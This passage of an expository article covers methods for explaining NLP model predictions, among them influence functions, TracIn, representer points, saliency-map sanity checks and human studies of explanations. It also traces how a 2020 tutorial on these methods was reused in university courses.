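A training example therefore has a large influence if its gradient is large, if that gradient moves the parameters in a direction that affects the prediction on the test input, and if moving them in that direction raises the loss on the other examples only slightly.

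A model with one parameter illustrates how accurate the estimate is. Suppose it predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4, the value that minimises the average of the loss (θ − *z*)²/2. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. The estimated change from removing 10 is (1/4) × (−6) = −1.5, which gives a new prediction of 2.5. The correct prediction is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The estimate is off because the formula divides by four, although only three examples remain. With 10,000 examples, that error would be negligible.

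For a network with *p* parameters, the Hessian has *p*² entries, or 10¹⁶ for 100 million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating the product of *H*⁻¹ and the test gradient in repeated steps, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They then compare the result with every training example's gradient.

One of their experiments is good evidence for the method. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, but first removed all but four of the children from the training data, leaving three who were readmitted and one who wasn't. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause wasn't obvious from the model's parameters, since 14 of the 127 input features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. For one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40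 times as influential as the next most influential patients. A developer who saw this would know what data to collect. According to Wagner, the presenters considered such explanations actionable because they can reveal problems in the data.

### What influence functions found in language inference

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Byron Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) tested the method on BERT. They trained it on 10,000 inference examples and then explained its predictions on HANS, a test set in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, whether or not the premise entails the hypothesis.

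In one case, BERT correctly answered that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager." The training examples that most supported this answer all had word overlap between premise and hypothesis, but they didn't involve managers or passive verbs. One paired the sentence "Because you're having fun." with itself. BERT may therefore have reached the right answer without understanding the passive. A saliency map is unlikely to show this, because it scores one word at a time and overlap is a relation between two sentences.

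Han and colleagues then measured how strongly the most influential examples, both for and against a prediction, tended to have high overlap. The measure was almost the same when BERT answered "entailment" (3.28 × 10⁻³) and when it did not (3.30 × 10⁻³), so the pattern was present even where it didn't determine the answer. On 50 ordinary inference pairs it was 0.65 × 10⁻³, which suggests that results on HANS overstate how much the model depends on overlap in normal use. Han and colleagues caution that finding a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model used it.

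To check the scores, they removed the 10% of training examples that most supported each prediction and retrained. Average confidence in the predictions fell by 11.62%, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.13%. This is good evidence that the scores pick out useful groups of 1,000 examples, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring example mattered.

Influence scores and saliency maps agreed fairly well on sentiment analysis. Training examples that contained a review's most salient word generally had more influence on its label. The trend reversed on natural language inference. Han and colleagues concluded that influence functions may suit inference better. Their argument about overlap supports this, but the disagreement alone would not be enough to tell which method was wrong.

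### Representer points

The tutorial's other method for tracing training examples is faster. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split a model's score for an input into contributions from every training example:

score(*x*) = Σ αᵢ (**f**ᵢ · **f**ₓ)

Here **f**ₓ is the list of numbers that reaches the network's last layer for the input, and **f**ᵢ is the list for training example *i*. The split is exact if training includes a penalty λ on the size of the last layer's weights and runs until the pull of the penalty and the pull of the loss cancel out. At that point, the weights equal a sum of the training examples' lists, each multiplied by

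αᵢ = −(1/2λ*n*) × ∂*L*ᵢ/∂scoreᵢ

A training example contributes a lot if its last-layer representation is similar to the input's and the model still has an appreciable loss on it, so an example the model already labels with near certainty contributes almost nothing.

The sign is also informative. In one case, a model misclassified an antelope as a deer. The training images that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes with other animals but were labelled as the other animals. A developer could fix those labels.

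With an already trained model, the whole procedure took less than a minute on a small image dataset. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the method is also more numerically stable than influence functions, but it depends only on the final layer. Representer points therefore cannot show that a training example mattered because it shaped the earlier layers.

### Cost and fragility

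The tutorial slides in Marasović's lecture list the weaknesses of influence functions as heavy computation, approximations that may be invalid, and influential examples that nobody can interpret. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one GPU to score 10,000 training examples for a single test input, even though they froze eight of BERT's twelve layers.

The approximations are a more basic problem because their derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is true of most neural networks. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for a network that broke both assumptions, but it had only about 2,600 parameters.

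In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the check on larger networks. They measured the correlation between the estimated ranking of influential examples and the ranking from actual retraining, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On handwritten digits, using the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a small network like Koh and Liang's but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. The correlation also depended on details of training, such as whether there was a penalty on large weights. For a tiny network that classified flowers, it was 0.97 with the penalty and 0.51 without it.

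On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. Retraining, the standard for comparison, was also unreliable, so the low correlations aren't evidence against influence functions alone. When Basu and colleagues trained the model a little longer on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could hide the effect of removing a single photograph. They suggest measuring the influence of groups of examples instead. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues wrote that the reason for the fragility was still unclear, and examined how researchers validate the estimates.

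### Tracing gradients through training

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the Hessian by following what happened during training. When a training step uses example *z*, it moves the parameters by −η∇*L*(*z*), where η is the step size. The loss on a test input *z*′ therefore falls by about η∇*L*(*z*) · ∇*L*(*z*′). Their method, TracIn, adds up these amounts. Because replaying every step would be impractical, the usual version uses only checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers save along the way:

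influence(*z*, *z*′) ≈ Σ ηᵢ ∇*L*(**w**ᵢ, *z*) · ∇*L*(**w**ᵢ, *z*′)

where **w**ᵢ stands for the parameters at checkpoint *i*.

TracIn also measures something different from the effect of removing an example and retraining. Suppose the training data contains two copies of the same review. Removing one and retraining would change almost nothing, so both would look unimportant, as with the words "mediocre" and "bad" earlier. TracIn gives both copies credit for the training steps in which they lowered the loss. A high TracIn score therefore doesn't mean that removing the example would change the prediction.

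To compare the methods, Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the images in a training set, then used each method to rank every image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. This shows that TracIn is good at finding labelling errors, which is useful but different from explaining a prediction.

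One of their text examples comes closer to an explanation. A classifier assigned Wikipedia articles to categories, and the test article was about Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister and president. The training examples that counted most against "office holder" were articles about artists with political connections, including a Polish poet who was also a politician and a musician whose father was a politician. A reader can easily see why these articles would confuse a model.

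TracIn also relies on approximations. Its ideal version assumes that each training step uses one example, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow. When training uses batches, TracIn has to divide each step's effect among the examples in the batch.

### Attribution for large language models

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability research, notes that TracIn needs no matrix inversion but may give less accurate estimates because it relies on selected checkpoints.

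Both options are harder to use with large language models. At the speed that Han and colleagues reported, scoring 100 million training documents for one prediction would take about 69 days on the same processor, and a larger model would take longer. TracIn needs a gradient for every document at every checkpoint, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Garima and colleagues kept this manageable on ImageNet by using only the last layer and compressing each gradient to 1,472 numbers. Doing the same with a language model leaves out the training documents' influence through the earlier layers.

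Pretraining also makes it harder to trace a prediction to training examples. Han and colleagues ranked the 10,000 natural language inference examples on which they had fine-tuned BERT, but BERT had already learned from a much larger body of text. If a pattern it learned there affected a prediction, the passages responsible could not appear in the ranking. A related concern in the tutorial slides is that the influential examples may be too specific to the choice of pretrained model. Even developers who can search the pretraining text need a way to check the influence estimates. Retraining a large language model without the suspected documents takes far more computation than the retraining that Basu and colleagues did on ImageNet, where they tested only 50 candidate images for each of two predictions.

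## How explanations are judged and how courses have used the tutorial

Wallace and colleagues listed evaluating explanations among the field's open problems. Explanations are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the correct one. A developer can compare a classifier's labels with labels from people, but there is no record of which words a deep network used.

Very simple models are an exception, and Durrett uses one to show how an explanation can look right and be wrong. The model adds up fixed points for each word: −1 for "the", −1 for "movie", +3 for "good" and 0 for "bad". It scores "the movie was good" at +1 and "the movie was bad" at −2, so it gets both right. Most people would explain the second score by highlighting "bad", but the −2 came entirely from "the" and "movie". The same highlight would look just as convincing for a network with 100 million parameters, where nobody could show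 that it was wrong by reading off the points.

Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. Some change the model and check whether the explanation changes too. Others give people the explanation and measure what they can do with it.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, from the output layer down until nothing learned remains, and draws a saliency map at each stage. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a network until it has memorised over 95% of them, so it can only guess on new images. In both tests, if saliency maps reflect what a model has learned, the resulting maps should look very different from those of a normally trained network.

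The team ran the tests on image classifiers. Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. Wagner records that the tutorial's presenters warned about explanations of this kind.

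Integrated gradients gave mixed results. Randomising several blocks of layers left the outline of a bird visible, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. The outline remained because integrated gradients multiplies each average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. For a white digit on a black background, with black as the baseline, every background pixel scores zero whatever its gradient is, so all the importance falls on the digit even if the network has learned nothing.

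AllenNLP Interpret takes the length of each token's vector of scores, which removes the signs. In the image tests, the signs were the part that responded to randomisation. Text has no blank background, so the same problem may not arise, but it would be worth running the test on text before trusting the tool's saliency maps.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. Plain gradients passed, yet Wang and colleagues later used a "facade" network to manipulate them almost at will. Integrated gradients were harder to manipulate this way but could still look convincing on a randomised network. The two experiments expose different faults, so neither ranks the methods overall.

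A failed test is also hard to interpret. If a picture contains only one object, maps from a trained and a random network may both cover it because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests with two objects in each picture, such as a shape and a digit. One model learned to name the shape and another the digit, so a good method should highlight different objects for the two models. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. The original failure is still good evidence that guided backpropagation can produce a tidy map from a random network, but it does not show that its maps never contain information about a trained one.

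Researchers have since run similar checks on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a language model's internal numbers down into "features" people can try to name. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on a normal language model with others trained on copies with random parameters. Automated ratings of how closely written descriptions matched the features were similar for both, so a high rating doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead randomises the autoencoder, comparing fully trained versions with baselines that have some parameters frozen at or near random values.

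### Tests with people

According to Wagner, the presenters advised developers to start by deciding what they want an explanation for. Some projects need none, for example when test accuracy already measures what the developer cares about. For the rest, the presenters described three tests:

1. Debugging. People look for a model's errors for a fixed time, with or without explanations. The researcher counts the errors they find and how many of these the developers have an idea how to fix.
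2. Collaboration. People do a task with different kinds of help from the model, and the researcher compares their accuracy.
3. Imitation. People study explanations of a model's predictions and then try to predict its outputs.

Debugging is closest to the reasons the presenters gave for wanting explanations. The earlier newsgroup and hospital cases show that an explanation can reveal a serious fault. To find out how much explanations help in general, researchers would have to compare developers who have them with developers who don't.

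### Working with a model

Many studies of people working with models had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the model alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with help, but the model scored 87.0% by itself, so people would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

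The team chose test items on which the model was about as accurate as a person, so that people would have something to contribute. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering questions from a law school admission test. Each review task had 50 items, and the model was right on 84% of them. On the reviews, workers earned a small bonus for each correct answer and a larger one for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the model.

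Everyone who got help saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation could be the words LIME picked out for the predicted label, the words it picked out for both labels, or phrases one of the researchers chose by hand. Each group had about 100 people.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when shown the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when also shown LIME's highlights for the predicted label. The difference between 89% and 88% was not statistically significant. On all three tasks, people with any kind of help beat both the model and people working alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over confidence. Even the hand-picked phrases did no better than LIME's highlights.

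The averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more likely to agree with the model whether or not it was right, which helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were obvious, so people had learned to rely on the model less.

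The presenters called confidence a strong baseline for such tests, and the beer reviews show why. The team split the 50 reviews in half by the model's confidence. The model made one error in the more confident half and seven in the other. Someone who accepted every answer in the confident half would get 24 of 25 right. If they judged the other 25 alone with the usual 82% accuracy, they would score 89% overall, the same as the confidence group. The match may be partly luck, since reviews that are hard for the model may also be hard for people.

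Unlike a highlight, a confidence score can warn readers that the model may be wrong. For one book review, the model wrongly chose "positive" with 62.7% confidence. That percentage gives readers a reason to be careful, while a highlight on the review's most positive sentence supports the wrong answer. Confidence also needs no extra method to compute, but it must be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. The raw scores were poorly calibrated, so the team had to correct them first.

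Newer evidence is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gains were larger in studies where the AI explained itself. But the main problem remains, since in studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

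Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this last finding is exploratory and doesn't show that explanations caused the gains. It is also compatible with the beer review results. If explanations make people agree with an AI more often, people will do better whenever the AI is more accurate than they are, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. The finding also provides little evidence about saliency maps, because the analysis excluded studies of simple predictive models and did not compare explanations with confidence scores.

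### Predicting a model's behaviour

The imitation test avoids the lack of a correct explanation. Nobody can look up why a model made a prediction, but anyone who can run the model can look up what it predicts. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this to compare five methods. (This is Mohit Bansal, not the Gagan Bansal who led the study of beer reviews.)

They gave 32 trained students two kinds of test. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output on an altered version of that input, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was right on only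 half of the inputs, so students could not succeed by giving the true answer.

The five methods were LIME, Anchors, "decision boundary", "prototype" and a combination of all four. The decision boundary method showed a series of edits that changed the label. The prototype method used a separate classifier that showed a similar known example as the reason for its label. The table gives the change in students' accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Before seeing explanations, students averaged 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on records used to predict a person's income.

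| Method | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 |
| All combined | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 |

Only LIME on income records showed a clear gain. No method did on text, the tutorial's subject, but the confidence intervals are so wide that LIME might have raised accuracy by ten points or lowered it by eight. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.53 points. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

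In one example where the explanations failed, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. Anchors had given "bittersweet" as its rule, which doesn't apply to a sentence without that word. LIME had given every word it listed a tiny weight, so nothing suggested that these changes would matter. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

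Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings did not predict whether the students would answer correctly. LIME had the highest average rating on film reviews, where it raised accuracy by less than a point. Developers who ask users whether they like an explanation are therefore probably measuring plausibility.

Durrett objects that people don't need to predict a model's output. That is fair for most users, but a developer can check whether an explanation is faithful by making such a prediction, without recruiting anyone. In an example Durrett gives from research by Ye and colleagues, a model answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries, and a saliency map highlighted the word "documentary" in each film's description. This suggests that changing one of them to "romance" would change the answer. The model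 still answered "yes" even with both words changed, so a sensible-looking map had led to a wrong prediction.

### Two other tutorials from 2020

The tutorial was one of three on related subjects in 2020. In July, Yonatan Belinkov, Sebastian Gehrmann and Ellie Pavlick taught one at ACL that covered probing, diagnostic test sets and interactive visualisation. Wallace, Gardner and Singh referred their audience to it for the first two. Probing is also hard to evaluate. Even if a probe can identify nouns from a model's internal numbers, the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned the task by itself.

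The NeurIPS tutorial *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions* took place on 7 December 2020, 18 days after the EMNLP tutorial. Singh presented at both. The NeurIPS tutorial covered machine learning models in general, while the EMNLP one concentrated on text.

### Reuse in university courses

Greg Durrett used the tutorial in a lecture at UT Austin in the autumn 2020 term. The lecture credits it on a slide that shows LIME's weights as highlighted words and on a closing slide that lists other ways to explain a model. The LIME credit also appears in UT Austin slides from spring 2021, autumn 2021, autumn 2022, autumn 2023 and spring 2024. Durrett left out the material on tracing predictions to training examples. He added a discussion of faithfulness and plausibility, and the experiments on beer reviews and on predicting a model's behavior.

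The 2020 lecture concluded that there were "no positive results" on people and AI working together with explanations. By 2024, Durrett had changed "no" to "few". Both versions state that explanations helped slightly in the beer review study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, "but AI is still better". That describes the earlier studies they criticised, but in their own experiment, every group that had help beat the model.

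Marasović's 2022 guest lecture at the University of Washington borrowed more, taking its slides on saliency maps and influential training examples from the tutorial with slight changes. It added explanations in plain English, which can state reasons that highlighting cannot show because they appear nowhere in the input. For example, a model asked where a frisbee in play is likely to be can answer "air" and explain that a frisbee is a disc designed for skimming through the air. The lecture also warned that such explanations can deceive users.

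Another addition, MiCE by Ross, Marasović and Peters, builds directly on the tutorial's use of gradients. It looks for a small edit that changes a prediction to a chosen label. It uses gradients to find the most important words, blanks them out, and has a second language model fill the gaps with text that suits the new label. It tries blanking out different amounts of text, keeps the three best candidates and repeats, testing up to 420 versions of one text. MiCE is slower than HotFlip but produces more natural text.

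In one long, enthusiastic film review, MiCE changed the model's label to negative by replacing "7/10" with "4/10". This suggests the model relied heavily on numerical ratings, which a developer can test by changing the ratings in other reviews. Marasović nevertheless told students that there was "no convincing evidence yet" that explanations of single predictions help people who use language technology.

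Marasović later built a course around that problem, the University of Utah's *Local Explanations for Deep Learning Models* (2023). Two of its topics repeat the tutorial's questions about input parts and training examples almost word for word. Marasović dropped the question about general rules and added topics on concepts that people can recognise, edits that change a prediction, and a model's certainty. Several sessions cover trust and the accuracy of people and AI working together. Students had to define what an explanation was for, then prepare a user study and try it on their classmates. The presenters had recommended both steps in 2020.

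The slides for *Interpreting NLP Models*, an autumn 2025 lecture in Ohio State University's CSE 5525, credit Durrett among others, and the tutorial's material probably came through Durrett. The LIME and closing slides still credit the tutorial. The lecture adds probing and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. It also covers two ways to use such findings: editing a model's parameters to change a fact it has learned, and adding numbers to its internal representations to steer its output.

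The Ohio State lecture repeats a remark from Durrett's 2024 slides that research on explanations had taken "a bit of a back seat" in the era of large language models. One likely reason is that the tutorial's methods suit classifiers. A saliency map explains a single output, but a chatbot's answer consists of hundreds of tokens, each with its own prediction. The presenters had listed tasks other than classification as a direction for future work.

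Universities still teach the methods. The University of Cambridge's 2025–26 course *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, whose syllabus doesn't mention the tutorial, has ten lectures, including one on saliency and perturbation methods, one on influence functions and related techniques, and two on mechanistic interpretability. Students do one practical on scoring input features and another on mechanistic interpretability. At Stanford University, Huang (2025) planned to cover attribution in *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, alongside stress testing, probing and experiments that change a model's internal values.

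A Saarland University seminar, lacoco-lab's *Interpreting and Analyzing Neural Language Models*, has a different balance. Its 2025 timetable is mostly about mechanistic interpretability, with one week on attribution that has the integrated gradients paper as optional reading. Another week's optional reading is about testing sparse autoencoders on randomly initialised models, the same kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues had introduced for saliency maps.
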